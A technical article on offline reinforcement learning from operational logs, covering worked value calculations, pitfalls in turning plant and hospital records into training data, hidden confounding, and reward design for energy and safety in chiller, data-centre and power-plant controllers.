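# Offline reinforcement learning from operational logs and the problem of incomplete coverage

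## What it means to learn a control policy from logs

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision rule from records of past operation, without trying any actions on the live system during training. The records may come from a process plant, a warehouse, a vehicle fleet or a hospital, where a computer logged each decision by an operator or automatic controller, along with the conditions at the time and the outcome. The aim is a rule that performs better than the operators or controller that made those decisions.

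The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions in which each decision changes the situation for the next. A building operator who turns down a fan saves electricity now but may have an overheated room an hour later. A good rule for controlling the fan balances the savings against that risk.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

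The *state* describes the system at the moment of decision, and the *action* is what the controller then does. The *reward* is a number that scores the step, with penalties recorded as negative rewards. A *transition* is one record of state, action, reward and next state, and the log is a collection of transitions. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state, sometimes with some randomness. The *logging policy* is whatever chose the actions in the log, whether operators, a rule-based controller or both.

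*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (Li, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Amazon. Machines in a warehouse scan and label packages and release them onto conveyors, which clog when packages arrive too fast. The action is how strongly to throttle each machine over the next 15 minutes. The reward is a weighted sum of two percentages, one for the backlog before the machines and one for the congestion after them. The state includes recent picking and packing activity as well as current conditions, because standard theory assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and a single snapshot of a conveyor leaves some of that out. The team trained on 65,088 records and tested on 21,510 later ones.

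A policy's score is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward *t* steps ahead is weighted by γ to the power *t*, where γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite when the process has no natural end, and γ determines how far into the future rewards matter much. Li and colleagues discuss a discount of 0.6, at which the first hour (four steps) carries nearly 90% of the total weight. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is ten steps for a discount of 0.9.

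### The cooling-room example

In an invented example, a room is either normal or hot, and a controller sets the fan to low or full. The room starts normal, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Logging policy's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low fan | −1 | Hot with probability 0.1, otherwise normal | 90% of the time |
| Normal | Full fan | −3 | Normal | 10% of the time |
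| Hot | Full fan | −3 | Normal | Always |
| Hot | Low fan | −1 | Shutdown with probability 0.2 (an immediate extra −200, then the process ends), otherwise hot | Never |

To compare actions, reinforcement learning uses the *Q-value*: the expected total future reward of taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. Q-values obey the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

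Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s and a are the present state and action, r is the expected reward for this step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy chooses there, and E is the average over chance. An action's value is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. If the process ends, the second term is zero. The value of a state is the average of its Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action.

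For the logging policy, let N be the value of the normal state and H the value of the hot state. In a hot room the operators always use full fan, which costs 3 and restores normal:

H = −3 + 0.9N

In a normal room they use low fan nine times out of ten:

N = 0.9 × [−1 + 0.9 × (0.9N + 0.1H)] + 0.1 × [−3 + 0.9N] = −1.2 + 0.819N + 0.081H

Putting the first line into the second gives N = −1.443 + 0.8919N, so N = −1.443 / 0.1081 = **−13.35**.

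Now take the policy that always uses low fan in normal and full fan in hot. The equation for H keeps its form, and the one for N becomes:

N = −1 + 0.9 × (0.9N + 0.1H) = −1.27 + 0.891N

That gives N = −1.27 / 0.109 = **−11.65**, a total discounted penalty about 13% smaller than the logging policy's. No other policy built from logged actions does better. For example, running the fan on full all the time gives a reward of −3 at every step and a value of −30. The improvement comes from using low fan in a normal room, where its Q-value under the better policy is −11.65, compared with −13.49 for full fan. Full fan adds an immediate penalty of 2 for the extra power, while avoiding a one-in-ten chance of a hot room is worth only about 0.17 after discounting.

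This policy is also the best one overall, because low fan in a hot room has an expected reward of −1 − 0.2 × 200 = −41 on the first step alone. We can calculate this from the table, but a learner has only the log, in which low fan in a hot room never occurs.

### Online learning, imitation and prediction

In online reinforcement learning, the learner acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again. Many online algorithms are "off-policy", meaning they can reuse data from older policies, but they still keep collecting new data. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define an offline learner as one that receives a single fixed set of transitions and interacts with the system only after training. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the control literature, counts training in a simulator as online because the learner can try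 an action there and see the result.

Imitation works from the same log but needs no reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a model of which action the logging policy takes in each state and then copies it. In the cooling room, a faithful copy reproduces the 90/10 mix and its value of −13.35. A copy that always took the most common action would follow the better policy, but only because the operators were already right nine times out of ten. Offline reinforcement learning uses the reward to improve on what it copies. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it can keep the good behaviour in a mixed log, drop the bad, and join good parts of different runs, even if no single run was good throughout. A run may have gone well by luck, which makes good behaviour hard to identify, but Q-values help because they average over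 outcomes. Chen and colleagues note that imitation may be enough if the log comes from near-expert operators.

Even then, copying errors can accumulate. Levine and colleagues cite a worst-case result for an imitator that errs in a fraction ε of the logged states: over H steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to H²ε. One mistake can take it into states that the log does not describe, where it keeps making mistakes. If an expert could label the states that the imitator reaches, the growth would fall to Hε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, and ignoring constants, the expected number of mistakes would fall from 10 to 0.1.

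Many plants already have models that predict outcomes, such as the temperature in an hour or the chance of a fault. These models usually forecast what will happen if the plant is run as it is now, but don't identify which action to take. A model that predicts the immediate reward of each action can be used to compare actions, but it leaves out everything after the next step. In the Amazon results, the best policy scored 22.97% above the logging policy on long-run reward but 114.20% below it on immediate reward, so ranking policies by immediate reward would have ruled it out. Both figures are estimates from the log; the team did not run the policy in the warehouse.

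### Why operators want it

Trial and error on working equipment is expensive and sometimes dangerous. *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues, 2022), written largely at Siemens, cites the risks of lost production, broken equipment and injured workers. In medicine, Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a half-trained policy. Fusion researchers face the same obstacle with tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines that hold hot plasma in magnetic fields. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) gives the cost and risk of live trials as the reason to learn from past experiments.

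The obvious alternative is to train the controller in a simulator, if a good one exists. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Engineers built a detailed simulator and tuned it on real measurements until its energy totals over two days came within 5 to 6% of the measured ones. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller supplied energy at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the existing rule-based controller. Over three days on the real network, it cost more than the rule-based controller, 8.6 cents against 8.3, and let the supply temperature fall further short of its target, by 3.5 kelvin against 1.1.

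The test lasted only three days, and the two real runs started from different conditions. The simulator was also only part of the problem, since the controller had no price forecasts and some of its odd habits, such as never switching on the second heat-and-power unit, had already appeared in simulation. Still, such simulators fall short for general reasons. Manufacturers often do not disclose how their local controllers work, components wear, and someone has to retune the model when a plant gets new equipment. Lademann and colleagues name offline reinforcement learning as their next step.

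Logs, by contrast, already exist. Swazinna and colleagues mention turbines that record sensor readings several times a second and car makers that collect driving data from part of their fleets, and they note that much of this data goes unused. Some logs also capture skill that no one has written down. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026), human operators still largely handle start-ups, shutdowns and changes of product grade in process plants, even where routine operation is automated.

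### From batch to offline reinforcement learning

The idea is older than its present name. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, set out to find a good policy from a set of transitions alone. Their procedure, fitted Q iteration, turns the task into a series of ordinary prediction problems:

1. Fit a model that predicts the immediate reward from the state and action.
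2. For every transition, add to its reward the discounted value of the best next action, as the current model estimates it.
3. Fit a new model to these totals, and repeat from step 2.

Each round accounts for one more step into the future. With exact calculation in place of the fitted models, each round also multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with a discount of 0.9, about 22 rounds cut it tenfold. Ernst and colleagues made no formal assumption about where the transitions came from. Swazinna and colleagues observe that, in practice, the early methods generally relied on data from random actions, which a working plant does not supply.

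The difficulty became clear with deep neural networks. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) trained a then-standard deep learning method on fixed data and got policies that did worse than those that had produced the data. They traced the failure to extrapolation error, the error in learned values for state-action pairs with little or no data. Prudencio and colleagues date the field's rapid growth from this work, which first appeared in late 2018. In a 2020 tutorial, Levine and colleagues described the problem, the methods and the open questions together. They preferred "offline" to "batch" because in machine learning a batch can also mean the data an algorithm processes at one time.

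Research has since moved closer to industrial problems. The fusion benchmark compares methods on four plasma-control tasks, using a model built from past experiments on the DIII-D tokamak, and no method performs best on all four. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) uses a fairly small set of past experiments to choose an algorithm for a trial on the machine itself. Theory has also advanced, and Chen and colleagues can state nearly exactly how much data a learner needs, though mainly for problems with a finite number of states and actions.

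Routine use of these methods lags behind the research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that many papers labeled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data. In the production systems it found, only a narrow part of the decision is learned, and the surrounding controller stays in place.

### Actions never taken and harms never seen

Two gaps in a log limit what can be learned from it. The first is the *unlogged action*, one that the log never shows in the state in question. To improve on the logging policy, a learner has to answer what Levine and colleagues call "what if" questions, and the log has no data on what happens if the fan is set to low in a hot room. An algorithm with data on low fan only from normal rooms, where it is cheap, may well predict that it is cheap in a hot one too. The tutorial assumes that the log covers the actions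 worth finding, because an algorithm can do nothing about it otherwise, but a plant operator has to check. The second gap is harm that has not happened yet. Suppose the operators had tried low fan in a hot room five times, with a one-in-five chance of a shutdown each time. The chance of seeing no shutdown is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three, and the log would then show a cheap action that had never caused a shutdown. Serious industrial accidents are usually much rarer than one in five, so an action can appear in a log thousands of times without once causing the harm it can do.

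## Turning raw logs into training records

Plant databases store time-stamped readings and commands, so someone has to build training transitions from them. Mistakes at this stage add false transitions to data that is already incomplete, and a learning algorithm trains on them as if they were correct.

Two cooling projects illustrate the work of turning logs into training records. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that Google DeepMind and the building-systems company Trane tested on two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. The team retrained the controller daily on data that included its own decisions, so it was not strictly offline. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tsinghua University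 system that learned from the past operation of two server rooms in a commercial data centre.

| | Chiller controller | Data-centre system |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 5 minutes | 5 minutes (2 on a small testbed) |
| State variables | 50, out of 176 available | About 80 |
| Action dimensions | 12, such as water temperatures and numbers of pumps | 22: a fan speed and a valve opening for each of 11 cooling units |
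| Records | About 10,000 a month | About 180,000 over 20 months in one room, 140,000 over 15 months in the other |

### The decision interval and the clocks

The decision interval is the time from one action to the next. It has to be long enough for an action's effect to appear, but short enough that a single record doesn't combine several decisions. The actions in a plant rarely all work on the same timescale. In the chiller project, a new water-flow setting took effect within about five minutes, while a constraint kept chillers from switching on or off more than once every two hours. Luo and colleagues kept the five-minute step and used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run.

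Changing the interval also changes how much time a given discount factor covers. A discount of 0.9 gives a horizon of ten steps, which is 50 minutes with five-minute steps and 20 minutes with two-minute steps. A team that moves from five-minute to one-minute steps would need to raise the discount from 0.9 to its fifth root, about 0.979, to keep roughly the same horizon.

The best evidence on overlong intervals comes from medicine, where staff act at irregular times and researchers usually average the records into time bins of equal length. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined intensive-care records in which a glucose reading came before a change of insulin dose. When both fell in the same bin, binning reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time. This happens because researchers pair each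 action with readings from the previous bin, to stop a policy from using readings taken after the action. If a glucose spike and the response to it share a bin, the spike appears to come after the insulin.

The team then trained three offline methods on data from 30 simulated diabetes patients. With four-hour bins, all three did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than the same methods trained on unprocessed records. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's performance from another policy's data, missed the problem: on binned records it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The size of the effect may differ in a hospital, because the simulator chose the times between decisions at random, whereas real clinicians come sooner when a patient gets worse.

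Shorter bins are only a partial solution. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. One- and two-hour steps did best overall, but the ranking changed with the training set-up, and all the scores were estimates from past records. An alternative is to keep the uneven intervals and discount by elapsed time, so that a state three time units away gets a weight of γ³. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) describes a general way to adapt value-based offline methods to do this.

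A badly set clock can reverse cause and effect, just as binning does. Suppose the cooling-room log receives each temperature reading one step late, while the fan commands carry the right time. In reality, low fan in a normal room leads to heat one time in ten, and full fan never does. When the log shows a normal room, the real room is already hot 9% of the time, and the operators then always choose full fan. The other 91% of the time the room is still normal, and they choose full fan in a tenth of those cases, or 9.1% of the total. In the log, a hot reading therefore follows full fan in a normal room about half the time (9 out of 18.1) and never follows low fan.

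Engineers can find such errors by checking that the equipment responded after someone changed a setting by hand. They can also test the fitted model against known physics. Luo and colleagues wrote a few dozen such tests, for example raising a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree and comparing the predicted change in energy use with the expected one.

### State variables

With so few records, extra state variables can make a model worse. Early models in the chiller project predicted energy use from the state alone and ignored the actions, which had hardly varied in the old data. The team cut the inputs to 50 measurements, chosen with engineers' help, so that the model would learn from the actions. This sometimes increased prediction error, but the team accepted that because the model then responded to actions more as the engineers expected.

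Cutting too far leads to *partial observation*, where the recorded state omits something that affects what happens next. A room at 24°C may be warming up or cooling down, and a single reading doesn't show which. The usual sign is that records with the same state and action have very different outcomes, or that prediction errors stay in the same direction for hours. Adding recent readings and actions to the state often helps. Sun and Tang do this with a recurrent neural network, which compresses a patient's measurements and treatments so far into a short list of numbers. They train it to reconstruct the current measurements and predict the next ones.

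Some logged variables won't be available to the controller, a situation that *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) studies. For instance, a laboratory result may be logged under the time the sample was taken, even though it arrived hours later. A policy that relies on the result will do well in tests but lack that input when it runs on the plant. The result is still worth keeping for training if the operators acted on it, and the section on hidden confounding below explains why.

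The readings also need checking. The chiller logs contained gaps, sudden jumps, impossible values, sensors stuck on one reading, and units that did not match those in the safety limits. Stuck sensors are easy to miss because each value is plausible on its own. Filling a gap with the last known reading produces the same flat line, so filled values should carry a flag.

### Commanded and executed actions

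The action in the log may not be what the equipment did. At the chiller sites, the building management system checked each command for safety and could change it before passing it on. In the data centre, Zhan and colleagues smooth the controls by sending the average of the policy's last five outputs. If the first four are 40% fan speed and the fifth is 90%, the fan gets 50%. A later training set that records the action as 90% will understate the effect of running the fan at 90%. If it records the policy's outputs anyway, the state should include the previous four outputs.

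Safety overrides cause a more dangerous error. If operators sometimes command low fan speed in a hot room and an interlock always substitutes full speed, a log of commands will show low speed returning the room to normal without a shutdown. If engineers also compute the reward from the command, low speed will appear to do this at a third of the cost. The commands are usable if the same interlock will stay in place, since it is then part of the plant, but a policy trained on them will depend on the interlock. It's safest to log both the command and the measured fan speed.

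When the log records only the command and not the action carried out, a correction is sometimes possible. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, study hospital records, in which the documented drug may differ from the one the patient received. They prove that the next state can supply enough information about the true action to estimate a policy's value correctly. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the record be better than a guess in every state and that recording errors be unrelated to the outcome once the state and true action are known. The correction would not help with the interlock, because the fan never actually ran on low in a hot room.

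### Shutdowns, overrides and missing endings

Each record should identify who or what was in control. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) notes that process-plant logs can combine manual operation with automatic supervision. At the chiller sites, control went back to the rule-based controller if the learned one exceeded a limit by too much or found no permitted action, or if staff stepped in. If the records don't show this change, the recovery is wrongly attributed to the learned controller. When Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers, they discarded the first two hours after each handover because the effects of one controller carry over into the other's time. For training, it is better to keep the overrides and label them, as they often come from the most difficult moments.

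The Bellman equation gives no value to anything after the end of a process, so it matters which records are marked as endings. Suppose a cooling-room file stops after a full-fan step because someone changed the disk, and the software treats this as the end of the process. The step then gets a value of −3, when under the best policy it should be −13.49. Where rewards are mostly penalties, a false ending makes the action before it look better than it is. The last record before a gap should be marked "logging stopped", with the next state unknown.

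The opposite mistake is to lose a real ending, for example because the incident cut power to the logging computer. Suppose operators had sometimes left the fan on low in a hot room, and each shutdown erased its own record. Every surviving record of that action would show a reward of −1 and no shutdown. A learner would then value always running the fan on low at −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10, which is better than the −11.65 of the policy that is actually best. More data would not help, because each new shutdown would also erase its record. Joining the records on either side of the gap is even worse, because the room then appears to go from hot to normal with the fan on low. Engineers may be able to rebuild the missing records from alarm systems, maintenance tickets and incident reports, so every gap in the log is worth checking against them.

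### Old records and a changed plant

Even correct records go out of date. Scale, dirt and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchangers over months and years and reduce its efficiency, which jumps back up after cleaning. Temperature sensors also drift, and recalibration shifts their readings suddenly. During the chiller trials, engineers made several changes to the software that turned the controller's actions into equipment commands. The same state and action could therefore have different results before and after a service visit.

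In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The learned controller adapted by setting the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F and break the limit. Luo and colleagues could detect the drift by comparing the two sensors when only one chiller was running, because the readings should then be almost the same.

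Engineers can correct old readings if they know the offset, or they can add the time since the last cleaning to the state. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that estimates the true state when readings carry an unknown offset. It had the lowest prediction error of the methods compared. Otherwise, engineers can either drop old records or retrain. The data-centre design allows for retraining on new logs every few months.

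These changes are one reason to split data by time, with all test records later than the training records, as the Amazon team did. In a random split, a test record from 10:05 has near-copies from 10:00 and 10:10 in the training set, and both sets include data from after each recalibration. If a model does well on a random split and much worse on later data, it has probably benefited from such copies, or the plant has changed. The split also needs a gap between the two periods if the training targets depend on later readings. In the chiller project the targets extended 15 minutes ahead, so without a gap the last training records would contain readings from the test period. Sun and Tang divided their data by hospital stay, which keeps each stay's records together but doesn't test for changes in practice over the years.

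### Hidden confounding

A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and its outcome. In a medical example from Levine and colleagues, a naive learner may conclude that any drug can cause death, because doctors do not prescribe drugs to healthy people.

The same thing can happen in the cooling room. Suppose that in one normal-room step out of ten, someone phones the operators to warn of a heavy heat load. They always set the fan to full after a call and otherwise leave it on low, and nobody logs the calls. For this case only, full fan no longer always keeps the room normal. The chances that the room turns hot are:

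| | Low fan | Full fan |
|---|---|---|
| After a warning (10% of steps) | 55% | 30% |
| No warning (90% of steps) | 5% | 0% |
| Same fan setting at every step | 10% | 3% |
| In the log | 5% | 30% |

Full fan reduces the risk of heat from 10% to 3%, but in the log it appears to be six times as risky as low fan. A larger log would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. The estimated risk for full fan is 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points from 100 full-fan records and about 0.5 from 10,000. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that recorded variables usually cannot determine the effect of an action without further assumptions or information. In a sequence of decisions, the hidden factor may also affect both the reward and the next state, as in the models in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement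 Learning* (2025), so the error can enter both terms of the Bellman equation.

Recording the warning would normally let engineers compare the two settings separately with and without a warning, and average the results if the controller itself will not receive the calls. But these operators always ran the fan at full after a warning and at low otherwise, so even a complete record would lack the data for these comparisons. Recording the calls would still help, because engineers could see that coverage is missing, whereas now the error is hidden.

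Adding history to the state works if the warning left some trace, such as a rise in server load a few minutes earlier. Coarse time steps can remove such traces. *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes the bias from binning as a form of confounding.

If neither is possible, engineers can still calculate bounds on each setting's risk. The operators used full fan in 10% of normal-room steps, and the room turned hot in 30% of those, which contributes 3 percentage points. In the other 90% of steps, the room might have turned hot every time or never under full fan, so the risk from always using it is between 3% and 93%. The same calculation for low fan gives 4.5% to 14.5%. The ranges overlap, so engineers cannot tell from the log which setting is safer.

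An assumption from physics narrows the bounds on risk. If full fan never makes heat more likely than low fan, with or without a warning, then full fan's risk is at most 7.5% and low fan's is at least 7.5%. The ranking comes entirely from the assumption, and the log only limits how large the difference can be. To learn the ranking from data, the operators would have to set the fan at random in some steps, regardless of the phone calls, which means experimenting on the live system.

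## Building a reward from safety and efficiency records

Plant logs rarely contain a reward, so engineers compute one afterwards for each transition from what the plant recorded between one action and the next. An energy meter gives the electricity used in the interval, and a production counter gives the throughput. Temperature and pressure readings show whether the plant broke a limit and by how much. Alarm logs and incident reports add events that no single sensor shows. Because the reward comes from stored records, a team that changes its priorities can recompute it for the whole log without collecting new data. However, the reward can't include anything the plant never measured, and someone has to decide how much to penalize an overheated room relative to each kilowatt-hour used.

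### Three reward designs

For the data-centre system, Zhan and colleagues put energy and safety into one formula:

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T − T_limit)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(L − L_limit))

Here f is a cooling unit's fan speed and o is its valve opening. T is the temperature at a sensor in the cold aisle, the passage from which the servers draw air, and its limit is 25°C. L is the temperature of the air leaving a cooling unit, and the team set its limit after consulting the site's engineers. The sums run over all units or sensors, and the β values are weights.

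The formula cubes the fan speed because fan power rises with the cube of speed. A fan at 80% speed draws 0.8³, or about 51%, of its full power. The temperature penalty is smooth and starts to rise before a breach. For one sensor it is 0.007 at five degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 5.007 at five degrees above. Well above the limit, each extra degree adds about 1. Each weight is the reciprocal of its term's average in the log, so every weighted term averages 1. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive. In tests on two server rooms, the system used 14 to 21% less cooling energy per unit of server energy than the existing controllers.

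*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that adjusts combustion in four coal-fired power plants in China. The reward is 0.8 times combustion efficiency plus 0.2 times the reduction in nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. Efficiency gets the larger weight because it is many plants' main concern. Modern units already reach 90 to 94% efficiency, but a 0.5% improvement can save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. One unit of efficiency counts as much as four units of emission reduction, so the effect of the weights depends on how engineers scale the two quantities.

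DeepThermal handles safety outside the reward. A record gets a *constraint cost* if the unit misses its required load or if a pressure or temperature leaves its range. DeepThermal adds these costs together, using weights from experts, and requires the expected discounted total to stay below a single threshold.

The chiller controller has the simplest reward, the negative of the energy the plant uses in each five-minute step. Luo and colleagues express everything else as limits, 59 on the actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Software can check an action limit, such as a maximum temperature setting for a chiller, before it sends the command. Checking a limit on a reading, such as a water temperature of at most 45°F over the next few steps, requires a forecast. The controller discards any action predicted to break a limit, then usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted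 energy use, with an allowance for uncertainty. It cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at the two sites.

| | Data-centre system | DeepThermal | Chiller controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fan speed cubed and valve opening | 0.8 × combustion efficiency + 0.2 × emission reduction | Energy used |
| Safety | Temperature penalties inside the reward | Load, pressure and temperature costs, added together | 83 separate limits |
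| What people had to choose | Temperature limits and a rule for the weights | Reward weights, cost weights and one threshold | Every limit |

The energy savings do not rank the designs, since the equipment, the learning methods and the controllers used for comparison all differ.

### How the weights set the price of a risk

In the cooling room, the reward charges 1 for low fan, 3 for full fan and an extra 200 for a shutdown. The size of that last penalty decides whether the best policy avoids shutdowns. Call it P. Running the fan on low for one step in a hot room, and following the original best policy after that, has a value of:

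−1 − 0.2P + 0.9 × 0.8 × (−13.49) = −10.71 − 0.2P

Full fan has a value of −13.49, so low fan is better whenever the shutdown penalty P is below about 13.9. With a penalty of 10, the best policy never cools a hot room, which leaves a one-in-five chance of a shutdown at every hot step.

Most of the 13.9 threshold comes from the process ending at shutdown. The room then incurs no more penalties, avoiding 0.9 × 11.65, or about 10.5. If the room restarted in the normal state instead, the threshold would be only 3.4. If a plant restarts after a trip, the records should therefore include the restart and its costs. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the threshold. This doesn't change how policies rank in a process that never ends, but if the process can end, a positive constant favours policies that keep it running.

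The data-centre rule for the weights saves engineers from picking numbers by hand, but it makes the penalty for heat depend on how operators ran the room in the past. In an invented example, two rooms each have one sensor, a 25°C limit and one fan that always ran at 80%. One room stayed at 20°C throughout the log and the other at 25°C. The average temperature penalty is 0.0067 in the cool room and 0.69 in the warm one, so the weights are about 149 and 1.4. The same breach is therefore penalised roughly 100 times as heavily in the cool room, and the room already at its limit gets weaker protection. Slowing either fan to 70% cuts its weighted fan term from 1 to 0.67. That saving offsets a rise to 20.3°C in the cool room, but in the warm room it offsets a rise to 25.4°C, which breaks the limit.

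Zhan and colleagues tested the cold-aisle weight on a small rig with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. They trained policies with the weight at one, five and ten times its default value, then ran each for six hours at low and at high server load. None broke the limit. Cooling energy was 29.66%, 29.37% and 30.95% of server energy at low load, and 26.89%, 27.50% and 26.05% at high load. The team concludes that the reward needs little tuning. However, the runs were short, and the test did not include lower weights, where breaches are more likely.

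### One weighted sum or separate limits

A weighted sum works with any standard learning method, but a large enough energy saving will outweigh the penalty for any breach. A separate limit rules out that trade-off. If engineers forbid shutdowns in the cooling room, no energy saving can justify running the fan low when the room is hot, provided the learner has information showing that low fan speed causes shutdowns. Engineers can also state a limit in units they already use, such as degrees.

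The two approaches are mathematically close. During training, DeepThermal turns its limit into a weighted sum and raises the weight on the constraint cost for as long as that cost exceeds a threshold the engineers choose.

A reading just inside a limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that saves energy by running warmer will tend to run right up to the limit. The smooth data-centre penalty discourages this a little. A limit on an expected total, like DeepThermal's, also allows some breaches. If each breach counts as 1 and the discount is 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 permits a breach in 5% of steps. Combining several kinds of breach into one total lets the policy trade one kind for another, for example by holding pressure more tightly and missing the load more often.

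Luo and colleagues used sensor limits instead of penalties because they found specific penalty values very hard to elicit. Penalties would otherwise have been suitable, since small breaches of the limits were acceptable. The limits were also difficult to obtain. A facility manager could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never needed to write down every rule in advance. One temperature limit depended on a nested formula of several measurements and manager-chosen values that could change over time.

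Some of the resulting rules conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. In other cases, the old rule-based controller took actions that the learned controller would also have chosen but was not allowed to take under the stated limits. The team worked with Trane to relax those limits. The rule-based controller also broke some of the stated limits during the trial because they were too tight.

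Engineers can look for mistakes in the proposed limits before training by applying each limit to the log and counting the breaches. If operators broke a limit every day without harm, it may be too strict or refer to the wrong sensor. The limit may also be sound and the operators lucky, so someone who knows the equipment has to decide which is true.

### Faults in incident records

An energy meter records every interval, but an incident report exists only if someone writes it. If operators had sometimes left the fan on low in a hot room, the log would show every shutdown that followed, but the reward would include the penalty of 200 only for shutdowns that someone reported. With one report for every 20 shutdowns, the average penalty would be 10 per shutdown. That is below 13.9, so the learner would favor leaving the fan on low despite the risk.

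If staff report the same known fraction of incidents whatever the action, engineers can scale up the penalty to compensate. It's harder to correct for reporting that depends on the action. Suppose manual and automatic control each lead to an incident in 1% of hours. Staff report every incident under automatic control but only half of those under manual control, where they may get the blame. Manual control then appears twice as safe. Automatic alarms avoid this problem, but a single fault can set off dozens of them. A reward with a penalty for each alarm will penalize faults near many sensors too heavily unless engineers group alarms from the same fault.

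Harm may also come long after the action that caused it. With a discount of 0.9, a penalty of 200 that arrives 50 steps later counts for about 1, because 0.9 to the power 50 is about 0.005. At five-minute steps, that delay is just over four hours. An action that is certain to cause the harm would then score better than one that prevents it but lowers the immediate reward by 2. Raising the discount to 0.99 makes the delayed penalty count for about 121. The chiller controller's forecasts cover only 15 minutes, so they would miss this harm.

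A longer horizon doesn't help if the state doesn't record the damage. Suppose frequent starts wear out a compressor, but no state variable counts them. The penalty then falls on whatever the controller was doing when the compressor failed. Adding a running count of starts to the state lets the learner attribute the failure to the frequent starts.

Some reports give only the shift in which an incident happened. An eight-hour shift has 96 five-minute steps, so spreading a penalty of 200 evenly puts about 2.1 on each step, and the action responsible gets only about 1% of the total. If the fan was on low for most of the shift, the low setting gets most of the penalty, whatever caused the incident. Applying the full penalty at the end of the shift penalises the handover instead. Sensor readings can often narrow down the time, for instance to the first temperature breach of the night. Where they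 can't, it is safer to keep the report for checking finished policies than to add it to the training data with a made-up time.

### Near misses as a substitute

Logs contain few serious incidents, so engineers may penalise near misses instead. In driving, one measure of a near miss is *time to collision*, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that is 30 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second has a time to collision of five seconds. Ordinary trips produce many such readings, so a learner gets far more data than it would from crashes.

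However, the time to collision is infinite when two vehicles travel at the same speed, no matter how close they are. A car five metres behind a lorry, with both at 30 metres per second, would get no penalty, although its driver would have little time to react if the lorry braked. A policy trained on this measure alone could learn to tailgate. Engineers can add a penalty for a short time gap, which is the distance divided by the following car's speed, or 0.17 seconds in this example.

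Any substitute also has to predict harm under the new policy, but the log shows only how well it predicted harm under the old one. Among human drivers, short times to collision may go along with tiredness or distraction, which also cause other kinds of crash. A policy that keeps a longer distance from the car ahead might therefore not reduce crashes at junctions. The 25°C limit in the data centre is a substitute too, since the operator's real concern is the servers.

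### Learning the reward from people

When nobody can write a satisfactory reward formula, people can score some of the records and a model can learn to score the rest. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) apply this to insulin dosing in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*. A patient looks at a chart of past glucose readings and draws a curve beneath it that ranges from −1 for moments that went against the patient's goal to +1 for moments that met it. A neural network learns to predict the curve from the records and then labels the full dataset.

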